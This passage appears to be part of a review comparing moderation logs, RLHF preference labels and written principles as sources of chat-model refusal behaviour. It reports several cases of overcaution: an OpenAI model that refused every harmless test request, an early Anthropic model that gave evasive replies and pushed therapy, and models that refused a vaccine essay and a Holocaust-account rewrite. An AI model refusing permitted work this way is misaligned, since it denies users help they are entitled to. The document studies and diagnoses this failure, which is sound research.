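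Researchers could look for the influence of actual deletions by asking models about events that censors treated unusually, such as the rumour about iodised salt that they suppressed in 2011. A regulator's list of forbidden topics would probably not mention salt. If a model refused or deflected questions about such events but answered questions about similar events that censors had left alone, deletion records would be a more plausible source of its behaviour. Researchers would also need to check that the model knew the facts, or they might mistake a gap in its training text for a learned refusal.

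### Moderation tools and models from elsewhere

Audits outside China have found familiar errors but offer even less evidence of what causes them. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw with about five million queries in 2024. The services often relied on identity words such as "black" to detect hate speech. They wrongly flagged harmless text about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ people, including replies that challenged hate speech. They also missed hateful text that avoided the usual words.

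Google's service had the worst result. The researchers gave it 400 short texts about Jewish people, half of them hateful and half harmless. It flagged 385, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. A language model wrote many of the texts, so they may not represent what people post.

Perspective made the opposite error on the same texts. It flagged only about 1 per cent of the harmless texts but missed 75 per cent of the hateful ones. Its scores separated the two kinds quite well, so a lower cut-off would have caught many more hateful texts.

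The companies don't disclose enough about their training data for auditors to trace these errors to particular moderators. Several services may have made the same kind of mistake because hateful text often contains identity words wherever a company collects it. The audit still matters for chatbots because, according to the researchers, OpenAI uses its service to filter hate speech for ChatGPT. A user could therefore encounter one of these errors even if the chat model would have answered.

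Audits usually test a model once, but its refusals can change while it is in use. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system that repeatedly asks models to reproduce passages from Wikipedia on 421 topics, including 20 that are heavily censored in China. They monitored GPT-4.1, GPT-5, DeepSeek and OpenAI's moderation service during the summer of 2025. Overall refusal rates were low, between 1.2 and 3.9 per cent, but DeepSeek, unlike OpenAI's systems, refused the topics censored in China at high rates.

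The monitoring also revealed changes that OpenAI had not announced. In August, GPT-4.1 began refusing much more text about Israel. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing text about abortion pills, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against people who mail the pills. Dai and colleagues treat these coincidences as leads to investigate, not as evidence of a cause.

A sudden change in a deployed model is more likely to come from an update or a new filter than from old moderation records in its original training data. Such a change also makes a single audit hard to interpret. A researcher who compared GPT-4.1's refusals with a platform's removals in July 2025 could have concluded that they differed on Israel, and a month later that they agreed, although the platform's log had not changed.

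## Values in preference labels used for RLHF

Developers collect preference labels specifically to train chat models with RLHF, which makes these labels one of the two main alternatives to moderation logs. Several companies and universities have published theirs, so researchers can often read the data itself, whereas auditors of commercial chatbots usually have to guess at the training data. Most of the evidence covers raters' choices and the reward models trained on them, though Anthropic and OpenAI have also described the effects on their chat models.

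### From two answers to a score

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with an Anthropic model and choose one of two possible answers at each turn. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI had raters rank four to nine answers to the same request. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

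Both teams then fitted a reward model using the standard Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that a rater prefers A to B is σ(r(A) − r(B)). Suppose seven of ten raters prefer a refusal to a helpful answer. If d is the refusal's lead in score, the total loss is −7 log σ(d) − 3 log σ(−d), which is smallest when σ(d) = 0.7, or d = log(7/3) ≈ 0.85. The lead would be the same if seven raters always preferred refusals and three never did, or if all ten were unsure and each had a 70 per cent chance of picking the refusal. The score averages the raters' choices, much as a classifier averages moderators' decisions.

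Preference labels still avoid several problems with moderation logs. Raters judge answers that a chatbot might give, so the developer doesn't have to turn removed posts into requests. Raters can also prefer partial help or a clarifying question, neither of which appears in a log of removals. They follow instructions the developer wrote for the task, and no platform worried about losing users or paying a fine chooses which answers they review.

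But the developer decides which requests to include. Ouyang and colleagues took most of theirs from OpenAI's customers, and more than 96 per cent of the data was in English. They also told raters to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, even if a request might be harmful, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same rater could therefore score a refusal lower when labelling training data than in the final evaluation.

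Bai and colleagues gave less direction and let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" as they saw fit. This makes hidden priorities harder to identify, because there is no detailed written policy to compare with the raters' choices.

### How often raters agree

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues found that OpenAI's raters agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. If every comparison were equally hard, this would mean that each rater picked the more popular answer about 84 per cent of the time. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63 per cent of the time on a set of about 320 examples. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since they describe small groups of raters judging long-obsolete models.

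OpenAI screened its raters for sensitivity to different groups' preferences and for their ability to spot harmful answers. A second group, hired without that screening, agreed with one another slightly more often, 77.3 per cent of the time, so screening didn't obviously make raters more consistent. *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022) quotes OpenAI's account of labelling sensitive text itself and then measuring raters' agreement with those labels. Screening may therefore have favoured raters who judged text as the researchers did.

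More recent studies also find disagreement, although in judgments of harm rather than choices between answers. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), two people applied the same written hazard categories to 200 answers. They disagreed on 29 (15 per cent) of the 193 answers that both felt able to judge. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) used language models to annotate BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. The labels from each pair of models differed on 10 to 20 per cent of samples, and the paper argues that people would probably disagree more.

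Random disagreement between raters does limited damage, since training averages most of it out. Bai and colleagues' largest reward model was trained on crowdworkers' choices, yet it agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. But Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that much of the disagreement isn't random. People often answer questions about values without a settled opinion, and small cues in the question can determine their answers. When Ghafouri and Choi's team dropped the least consistent raters from the data, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

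Dropping any raters would flip some close votes by chance, so bias may explain only part of that figure. However, Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the inconsistency pushes ratings in a particular direction, and hiring more raters of the same kind wouldn't cancel that out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that raters' working conditions could have a similar effect and proposes a test, but doesn't yet report a result.

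### How raters' work can produce over-refusal

Bai and colleagues collected separate labels for helpfulness and harm. For the harm labels, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful of its two answers, which then became part of the conversation. The researchers did this to explore the model's weaknesses thoroughly, but it meant that the data contained few good answers to harmful requests beyond the first exchange.

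An early version of the chat model learned to be too cautious. It recommended therapy or other professional help whenever users expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues explain that a reply such as "I can't answer that" was probably enough to earn a very good harmlessness score, and was easier to learn than a helpful reply. They partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning.

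*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a more extreme case at OpenAI. Raters scored four answers to each request from 1 to 7. They had detailed guidelines and had labelled similar requests for months, yet the first chat model trained on their work refused every harmless request in the test set.

Only a third of the harmless requests came with a refusal that raters had marked down, so the data contained three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones. As a result, the reward model learned to score a refusal of a harmless request almost as highly as a helpful answer. The safety labels made up only 1 per cent of its training data, but they affected every harmless request in the test.

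Mu and colleagues fixed this by adding a poorly rated refusal for every harmless request. The next model was usable, but in a blind test by researchers on the team it still refused about 15 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 2 per cent for a model trained only to be helpful. The raters may not have wanted so many refusals, but their labels, like a moderation log without reviewed examples of acceptable posts, gave the model too little evidence of when refusing was wrong.

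Mu and colleagues also describe a habit that did come from the raters. When ranking answers to people who had talked about self-harm, some raters favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would be useless to someone in another country. A reward model trained on these rankings could learn to score such answers higher, although nobody at OpenAI wanted that. Mu and colleagues blame instructions that left too much to raters' own assumptions, and note that correcting such a habit often means relabelling the data or collecting more.

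### Finding unstated values in the data

OpenAI's researchers could recognise the hotline problem because they knew what a good answer looked like. Other researchers have tried to find raters' priorities without knowing in advance what to look for.

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) drew up seven categories of human values from journals of philosophy, ethics and related fields. They hand-labelled 6,501 examples from Anthropic's published preference data, then trained a classifier to label the full dataset and two others. About two-thirds of the hand-labelled examples concerned finding information or gaining knowledge, and only 3 per cent concerned justice or rights.

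These figures probably reflect what people asked about more than what raters valued. In Anthropic's data, the classifier assigned "wisdom and knowledge" to 33.8 per cent of the preferred versions and 33.7 per cent of the rejected ones. Justice and rights accounted for 1.76 per cent of both. The method was unlikely to find much difference, because the two versions of a conversation are identical up to the last answer and the classifier read only the first 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. For another dataset, the researchers used only the first answer in each pair, regardless of which one the rater preferred.

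The hand-labelling revealed a weakness of comparisons. In one example, a user asked how to make society less beneficial to women, and the preferred answer went along with the idea. A rater who sees two bad answers can still only mark one as better, and the reward model then learns to score that answer higher.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied the differences between the two answers in each pair, because these reveal more about raters' choices. They converted each answer into numbers that represent its meaning and subtracted one answer's numbers from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to describe each difference using an average of four out of 32 features. A language model described each feature in words, and another checked the description against 300 other pairs. Finally, the researchers estimated how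 much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, after allowing for length.

The features captured about two-thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing, so they miss some of what raters responded to. They nevertheless revealed opposite attitudes to refusal in different datasets:

| Dataset | What the answer did | Change in its chance of being preferred (percentage points) |
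|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Engaged with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfilled a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 |
| PRISM | Declined to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| LMArena | Refused the user's request | −31 |

LMArena is a public website where people compare two models' answers to their own requests. Movva and colleagues read the examples in which this feature was strongest and found that many of the refusals were appropriate and that voters had preferred sexual or otherwise harmful answers, presumably because they wanted what they had asked for. Anthropic's crowdworkers also tried to obtain harmful answers, but Anthropic then asked them which answer was more harmful. The two datasets may therefore differ as much because of what people were asked to judge as because of who was judging.

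To find out whether LMArena voters' dislike of refusals affected a reward model, Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 of the labels that showed this dislike most strongly and retrained the model. Its accuracy on a safety test, where guessing would score 25 per cent, rose from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent, while its other abilities didn't measurably change. This is good evidence that a reward model can learn a priority nobody wrote down, and that a developer can trace it to particular labels. To correct it, the researchers had to decide that the voters were wrong, and a developer correcting a moderation log would have to make the same kind of judgment.

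The audit also found a possible source of collateral suppression. In Community Alignment, another public dataset, raters were 34 points less likely to prefer an answer if it mentioned environmental sustainability. Three-quarters of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism probably wasn't the main reason. The examples suggest that raters disliked irrelevant advice, such as a suggestion to rent second-hand clothes when the user had asked for elegant outfits. A reward model could learn to penalise the subject itself, even when a user needs to know about it.

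*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) offers another way to audit preference data, by turning it into a short list of principles that people can check for bias. When Movva and colleagues ran both methods on the same data, Inverse Constitutional AI produced broader principles and missed LMArena voters' preference for unsafe answers.

### Keeping raters' disagreements

A developer can model raters separately instead of fitting one score to everyone's choices. This requires enough raters to distinguish a real minority view from a mistake. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied HateXplain, a dataset in which three people labelled each post, and found that training on majority verdicts made models overconfident about posts on the border between hateful and merely offensive. But with three raters, a single dissenting vote might only mean that somebody misread the post. The paper didn't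 test reward models but suggests that they have the same problem.

*DICES Dataset* (2023) introduced safety ratings of chatbot conversations by a large and varied group of people. According to *SimBench* (2025), one part covers 990 conversations, with 173 raters from the United States and India and an average of 72 responses to each question. If 30 per cent of the population would call an answer unsafe, three randomly chosen raters would all miss the problem about a third of the time, whereas the share among 72 raters would usually fall between 20 and 40 per cent.

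*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a classifier that predicts each rater's verdict individually. The user decides how many jury seats each group of raters gets. The system then repeatedly draws juries with that composition, averages the predicted verdicts within each jury and takes the median across juries.

The choice of jury can decide the outcome. Suppose the system predicts that 80 per cent of landlords and 20 per cent of tenants would want a chatbot to refuse to write the Mill Street notice. On average, 60 per cent of a jury of eight landlords and four tenants would favour refusal, compared with 40 per cent of a jury of four landlords and eight tenants. Gordon and colleagues' method makes this choice visible, so that others can challenge it, but the developer still has to make it. A platform could build juries from a moderation log that identifies moderators,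 but the jurors could only be people it had already chosen as moderators.

Modelling individual raters doesn't always improve predictions by much. Movva and colleagues found that most Community Alignment raters preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18 per cent preferred paragraphs. Learning each rater's own preference from 16 conversations improved predictions of their other choices by at most 1.1 per cent on one measure. The researchers chose a format preference for this test because tailoring answers to people's politics could trap them in echo chambers. More contentious preferences also varied between groups. For example, raters' reactions to sustainability advice differed by political views and country, so a developer who hired different raters could end up with a different reward model.

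### Replacing moderators with raters

Preference labels probably do the most to reduce collateral suppression. Raters judge each answer individually, so the data doesn't include removals of whole threads or keyword filter mistakes. A developer can also add refusals of harmless requests and have raters mark them down. Training can go badly wrong when too many of those examples are missing, as it did with OpenAI's first model.

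Inconsistency is easier to measure in preference labels than in moderation logs, because a developer can send the same pair of answers to several raters. In the Reddit logs, only one moderator or bot had acted on most comments. But the agreement rates give little reason to think that raters are more consistent than moderators. Any advantage of preference labels comes from collecting several judgments of the same pair, which a developer has to pay for.

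The hidden priorities in preference labels come mostly from raters and researchers instead of platforms. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their training reflected the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)", which included about 40 contractors. At one stage of Anthropic's project, roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80 per cent of the data. These people had no platform to protect, but they had their own assumptions, as did the raters who favoured the US hotline. None of these studies compared a chat model trained on moderators' decisions with the same model trained on raters' choices about the same material, so it isn't known how much its refusals would differ.

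## Training from written principles instead of past decisions

Moderation logs and preference labels both teach a model from judgments about particular cases. In constitutional training, the other main alternative to logs, the developer writes principles and a language model uses them to judge or revise answers. Anyone can read the principles, but how the model applies them may be harder to see. Some of the evidence on this approach comes from training, but much of it comes from tests in which a model reads a policy in its instructions. These tests are easier to run but may give different results from training.

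### From sixteen principles to a reward

Anthropic introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The researchers started with a model trained with RLHF only to be helpful, and gave it 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of these, and a language model generated the rest by imitating them.

Suppose a prompt asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model provides it. The researchers then instruct the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, then rewrite the answer without it. They repeat this critique and revision four times, each time drawing a principle at random from a list of 16. Finally, they fine-tune a fresh pre-trained model on all the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

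Reinforcement learning comes next, with a model instead of people labelling harm. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A judge model compares them using a principle, such as choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say", and gives the probability that each is better. The reward model learns from these probabilities by the same formula as from people's choices, so a 70 per cent probability that a refusal is better has the same effect as seven out of ten raters preferring it. The researchers trained the reward model on one of these comparisons per harmful prompt and on 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. The rest of the process was the same as in RLHF.

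Letting the judge reason step by step made it better at recognising harm, but it also became nearly certain of every verdict, and the chat model's answers became more extreme. The researchers therefore kept the judge's probabilities between 40 and 60 per cent. This limits the score difference learned from any pair of answers to log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The setting affects how strongly the chat model learns every principle, but the principles don't mention it.

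Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful than similarly helpful models trained on human harm labels, and it almost never gave evasive replies. The comparison is somewhat unfair to human labels. Those labels came from Anthropic's earlier project, whose crowdworkers had rewarded evasion, while the people comparing the finished models were told to prefer answers that explained their objections. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this. Training on labels from raters who had the newer instructions might also have produced a less evasive model.

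Too much training made the constitutional model scold users and add stock reassurances, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage over-reaction. This seemed to help, but they judged the improvement only by reading the model's answers.

### Scoring rules and reasoning from the policy

At OpenAI, Mu and colleagues developed a more detailed use of written rules called rule-based rewards. They broke the policy into simple statements about an answer, such as "it refuses" or "it judges the user". A language model estimates the probability φᵢ that each statement is true, and the total reward is

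R = r + Σ wᵢφᵢ

where r is the score from a reward model trained for helpfulness and wᵢ is the weight of each statement. The weights depend on what the policy wants for that kind of request. The researchers set them using artificial answers that the policy already ranks from best to worst.

Suppose the reward model gives 1.2 to a refusal to write the Mill Street notice and 0.9 to the notice itself. The policy allows the request, so "it refuses" has a weight of −2. If the grader is 95 per cent sure that the first response refuses, that response loses 1.9 points and its total falls to −0.7, so the notice scores higher. Mu and colleagues' model scored 97.1 on a combined measure of avoiding unsafe answers and avoiding over-refusal, compared with 91.7 for the model trained on raters' labels after they had corrected its data.

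In both methods the policy shapes the reward, but the chat model doesn't have to learn the policy's wording. OpenAI changed this in 2024 with deliberative alignment. A reasoning model receives a request with the relevant policy text and works out how the policy applies before it answers. A judge model with access to the same text selects the good examples. OpenAI then removes the policy from the request and fine-tunes the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer, so that it learns to recall the policy without being shown it. OpenAI then trains the model with reinforcement learning, again using a judge that has the policy.

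OpenAI reported that this reduced over-refusal, made the model harder to trick and improved its behaviour on kinds of request that weren't in the training data. The reasoning can also help a developer find mistakes. If a model declined the Mill Street notice and cited a rule against spam, the developer would at least know which rule to check, whereas the forum's log has only "Other" as the reason.

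### Where people's judgment still enters

Bai and colleagues describe the principles they drafted as fairly ad hoc and think a larger group of people should redevelop them. They also point out that a developer can't avoid choosing principles and must either write them down or leave them implicit.

People also choose the prompts. All the harm comparisons in Anthropic's experiment began with attempts to provoke the model, so they contained little evidence about when refusing is a mistake. That evidence had to come from the helpfulness comparisons, which people labelled. A model trained with a constitution that has no rule against tenants' meetings could still refuse to help with them if the prompts included many threats against landlords and no ordinary meeting notices.

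The judge's verdicts also depend on its earlier training. When the principle is to choose the less harmful answer, the judge decides what is harmful based on its training text and any safety training it received. If a moderation classifier filtered that text, or the judge learned to treat organising as risky, its verdicts could pass the moderators' priorities on to the new model. Hiring more raters can reduce the influence of one person's habits, but a single judge applies the same habits to all 182,831 comparisons. No experiment described here traces a moderation habit through a judge to a new model.

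People are involved again when a developer checks the result. On its alignment blog, OpenAI says it tests models against its rules with an automated grader, GPT-5 Thinking, and a rubric for each prompt. To check a rubric, people write possible answers and label each one as following or breaking the rules. When the grader and a person disagree, further review may show that the rubric, the grader or the human label was wrong. Because the rules are written down, the developer can check the human labels against them.

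### Principles that leave more to judgment

Anthropic's newer constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, differs greatly from the original 16 principles. It has a few absolute prohibitions, but most of it explains how Anthropic hopes Claude will weigh things up, and why. Anthropic also argues in the document that narrow rules can generalise badly. In its example, a model trained to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't help the user, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to.

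OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, has also moved towards relying on models' judgment. The body of the *Model Spec* (2025) consisted of direct instructions to the model, with commentary in separate blocks. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

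Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) also reports that OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance and added a subsection on using context, such as earlier conversations, to work out what people want. Perspective never had that kind of information when it scored a comment.

The new Spec limits this judgment. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI warns against a model that follows its instructions too literally and against one that privately decides what somebody "really" wants. The model should point out consequences the person has overlooked and leave the decision to them. For the Mill Street notice, it might mention the risk of publishing an address and then write the notice anyway.

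Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the old one in practice. He contrasts its rules of action with the emphasis on character in Claude's constitution. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and teach little about hard cases. A developer who drops every disputed case from a moderation log creates a similar problem.

Relying on judgment also makes hidden priorities harder to detect. A model that refused to write a notice of a lawful meeting would plainly break a rule permitting such notices, but it would be much harder to show that the refusal was inconsistent with acting "with care". The Spec is also better evidence of what OpenAI intends than of what its models do. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

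### Whether reasons improve generalisation

Both companies expect a model that understands the purpose of a rule to apply it better in new situations. The training evidence is encouraging but indirect. In Kim and Kim's experiments, replacing stock refusals with reasons nearly doubled the share of harmless requests resembling harmful ones that a model answered. But those reasons explained why particular requests were refused, not why a policy existed. Deliberative alignment did well on unfamiliar requests, but it introduced the policy text, the reasoning and a judge together, so its success can't be credited to reasons alone.

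In Anthropic's first constitutional experiment, Bai and colleagues tried asking models for a revised answer without a critique first. Skipping the critique made small models' revisions more harmful but made little difference for large models. The critiques were also often inaccurate or overstated even when the revised answer was better, so a model can evidently improve an answer without correctly explaining what was wrong with it.

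Researchers could test this more directly by training two copies of a model on the same rules and answers, but including the reason for each rule in only one copy's training data. They would then compare the copies on requests that no rule mentions. If the copy trained with the reasons refused fewer harmless requests and no fewer harmful ones, the reasons would be the likely cause.

### A written policy against past decisions on Bluesky

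The closest direct comparison of written policies with past decisions uses posts from Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation labels. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) collected 4,000 posts with text and images for ModerationBench and asked models to judge them. They varied only the models' instructions, so the main comparison tests prompting, not training.

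Two of the researchers reviewed every post against Bluesky's categories of harm, and a third settled disagreements. The posts came in four groups of 1,000.

| Posts | How the researchers chose them | Share they judged harmful (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | From everything posted | 2.7 |
| Labelled | Evenly from the nine labels Bluesky mainly uses | 83.7 |
| Similar but unlabelled | The closest matches to the labelled posts | 34.6 |
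| Organisations | From verified accounts, such as news media and government bodies | 0 |

The reviewers upheld about 84 per cent of Bluesky's labels, so a developer who trained on a sample like this would teach the model a wrong label about one time in six. The unlabelled posts are a bigger problem. A developer looking for harmless examples that closely resemble the harmful ones would naturally take similar posts that Bluesky had left unlabelled, and more than a third of those broke the rules.

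Neither figure applies to Bluesky as a whole. The even sampling overrepresents rare labels, and the unlabelled posts were the most likely to contain missed violations. The reviewers also weren't professional moderators and saw each post without its thread, so they may have overturned some decisions about rudeness that made sense in context.

One set of instructions to the models contained Bluesky's written policy, which has 177 rules in about 3,000 words. Another contained past decisions, with ten posts for each label and ten harmless posts. The table shows the results for the random posts. The counts are calculated from the published rates, which are consistent with a set of 988 scored posts, 24 of them harmful.

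| Who judged the posts | Harmful posts found (of 24) | Harmless posts flagged (of 964) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's own system | 3 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.5, written policy | 16 | 13 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5, past decisions | 16 | 14 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4, written policy | 16 | 22 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4, past decisions | 22 | 48 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6, written policy | 14 | 31 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6, past decisions | 21 | 56 | 0.42 |

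Majumdar and colleagues emphasise that the two approaches did about equally well at their best, with F1 scores of 0.60 and 0.59. That difference comes from a single false alarm. When the other two models worked from past decisions, they found more of the harmful posts but also flagged about twice as many harmless ones (collateral suppression), a trade-off that F1 doesn't show.

The choice of examples may be partly to blame. Only about one in ten was harmless, and these came from organisations, so they gave the models little help with rude jokes or nude paintings. The models did much worse in another version of the test, which supplied the labelled posts most similar to the one under review, because they flagged too much, especially as "rude". The researchers drew these similar posts only from labelled ones, so a harmless joke would have appeared alongside similar jokes that Bluesky had all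 labelled. Past decisions might work better if they included closely matched harmless examples.

Even the smallest number of false alarms would matter on a real platform. Gemini flagged 13 harmless posts out of 964. At that rate, it would have wrongly flagged about 15 million of the 1.14 billion posts the researchers collected over ten months. Bluesky's own system missed most violations but raised no false alarms in this sample.

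The test also favours the written policy because the researchers decided the correct answers by applying Bluesky's categories themselves. If Bluesky's moderators had a hidden priority, a model that learned it from their decisions would score lower for applying it. Kim and colleagues' Reddit experiment instead treated the moderators' decisions as correct, and classifiers trained on past removals easily beat a model given the rules. Which method looks better depends on whether the goal is to follow a policy or to predict moderators' decisions.

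### Rules that models don't use

At least when models read a policy in their instructions, specific rules and exceptions seem to prevent more over-flagging than the reasons behind the policy. Adding these details to the bare definitions of the labels roughly halved how often models flagged random posts, and raised F1 by up to 25 per cent. Adding the reasons also helped, but less consistently, and combining them with the detailed rules slightly increased flagging.

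The researchers took the detailed rules from Hive, a company whose software applies six of the nine labels, because Bluesky doesn't publish its instructions to human moderators. The models had no equivalent rules for rudeness, intolerance and threats, which people judge.

Majumdar and colleagues then asked models to name the rules behind their verdicts on the labelled posts. Gemma never cited 50 per cent of the rules and Qwen3.5 never cited 48 per cent, including 40 per cent that neither model cited. Some of these rules may cover situations that didn't arise, and a model may follow a rule it doesn't cite. Still, a developer can't assume that a rule affects a model's behaviour just because the policy contains it.

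When Gemma and Qwen disagreed about a post, they usually relied on different parts of the policy. For example, Gemma classified a crude insult aimed at Christ as intolerance towards Christians, while Qwen classified it as rudeness. Two of the researchers reviewed the disagreements and often couldn't agree which model's decision was better. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was only 0.27, compared with 0.81 when reviewers decided whether posts were harmful. A written policy removes differences between moderators, but different readings of it can make decisions inconsistent again.

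The study's evidence about training comes from Llama Guard 4, a version of Llama 4 that Meta fine-tuned to recognise a fixed list of harms in chatbot conversations. Given Bluesky's policy, Llama Guard found 12 of the 24 harmful posts in the random sample and wrongly flagged 62 harmless ones. Ordinary Llama 4 found 20 and wrongly flagged 46. Meta didn't design Llama Guard for social media, so a poor result is unsurprising, but it suggests that a new written policy may only partly override the categories a model learned in training.

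Putting past decisions in the prompt also made Gemma about 6.5 times slower, because it had to read dozens of posts before each verdict. Training on the decisions avoids this delay, because the model learns from them in advance.

### When a definition changes only the explanation

Written policies are weakest when the meaning of a word depends on who uses it. Chance and Chang tested this with 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. Overall, models agreed poorly with these annotators, with kappas from −0.10 to 0.30. For the slur against Black people, nearly every system did worse than chance.

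The researchers then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions. This raised F1 for four of the systems and lowered it for Llama 3 and WildChat, so better wording can help. But the definitions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. The word "reclamatory", which appeared only in the new instructions, became the most characteristic term in explanations of why a use of the slur against Black people was derogatory. The models used the policy's vocabulary but may not have applied its distinction between reclaimed and derogatory use, so an auditor who read only the explanations might think the definitions had worked.

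Google's ShieldGemma had the largest gain in F1, from 0.45 to 0.64, after the researchers added a statement that reclaimed language is allowed. Its average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The statement therefore helped the model distinguish the two slightly better, but much of the gain came from scoring both kinds of use lower.

A sensible written policy may also fail to protect harmless speech. The policy behind Llama Guard 3 defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people for characteristics such as race. Friendly use of a reclaimed slur does neither, yet the model often flagged it as hate.

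The models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, were old, and newer ones may read context better. The annotators were also asked to assume that the author belonged to the group. A model can't learn that from the post alone or from any definition, which probably explains some of the disagreement.

### Conflicts and gaps in a specification

A policy can also contradict itself. To look for contradictions, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, had language models turn 150,000 random pairs of values into requests that set the two values against each other. They also made versions in which the user clearly favoured one value. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI then answered the requests. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how far it favoured each value, and measured disagreement among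 the models by the standard deviation of their scores. More than 70,000 of about 300,000 distinct requests produced substantial disagreement.

To test whether disagreement between models pointed to faults in the rules, researchers had three models judge, by majority vote, whether five OpenAI models' answers complied with a 2025 version of the Model Spec. All five models clearly failed to comply on 1.1 per cent of randomly chosen requests and 5.1 per cent of requests that divided them. When five quite different answers all fail, the rules may be at fault, though all five models may simply be bad at the task.

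Some of the conflicts are about when to refuse. Under the Spec, models were supposed to assume that users have good intentions, but also to withhold dangerous information. If a request could come from a researcher or from somebody planning harm, either answering or refusing could break a rule. A model trained on judgments from such a policy would learn inconsistent lessons, much as it would from moderators who disagreed.

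The rules also had gaps. When asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves, while others offered no alternatives, and the judges rated both kinds of answer equally compliant. If the reward came only from compliance, training would not favour the more helpful refusal.

The tests also revealed a possible hidden priority. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. But models were supposed to present views from across the spectrum of opinion under the Spec, and its examples included writing a business plan for a tobacco company without moralising. The refusals may reflect the Spec's accuracy requirement, but Zhang and colleagues think they contradict its other rules. Outsiders can raise this objection only because OpenAI publishes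 the rules.

The three judges disagreed fairly often among themselves, with a kappa of 0.42. In one case, a model had declined to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang and emojis. Gemini 2.5 Pro approved of the refusal because the Spec lets a model push back against a request that isn't in the user's interest. Claude Sonnet 4 objected because the Spec lets users transform their own material. If a developer used one of these models as the judge in training, that model's interpretation of the Spec would in effect become the policy.

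The failure rates don't represent typical requests, because the researchers designed theirs to be difficult. OpenAI has also revised the Spec since then. Developers can still use the method to find unclear rules before training, by looking for requests on which capable models or judges disagree.

### Logs, labels and principles compared

Developers combine these sources, so the comparison is about what each contributes. Anthropic's first constitutional model still learned helpfulness from human preferences, and developers can base a reward on both a moderation classifier and written rules.

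| | Moderation logs | Preference labels | Written principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | Moderators and filters, under pressure from the platform and sometimes the state | Raters, following the developer's instructions | The people who draft the text, then the model that applies it |
| **Whether reasons are recorded** | Sometimes, often as a vague tag | Usually not, only which answer the rater preferred | Often in the text, but a judge's stated reason may not explain its verdict |
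| **What is selected** | Posts that a user, a filter or a moderator noticed | Requests and answers that the developer shows to raters | Situations the drafters foresaw and prompts the developer chose |
| **How to find an error** | Review a random sample again with the full context | Give several raters the same pair, and look for features they reward | Compare the model's answers with the text, and look for cases that divide judges |
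| **How to correct it** | Relabel or remove the affected decisions, then retrain | Relabel or collect more comparisons, then retrain | Edit the text, then retrain, and check whether the judge's own habits persist |
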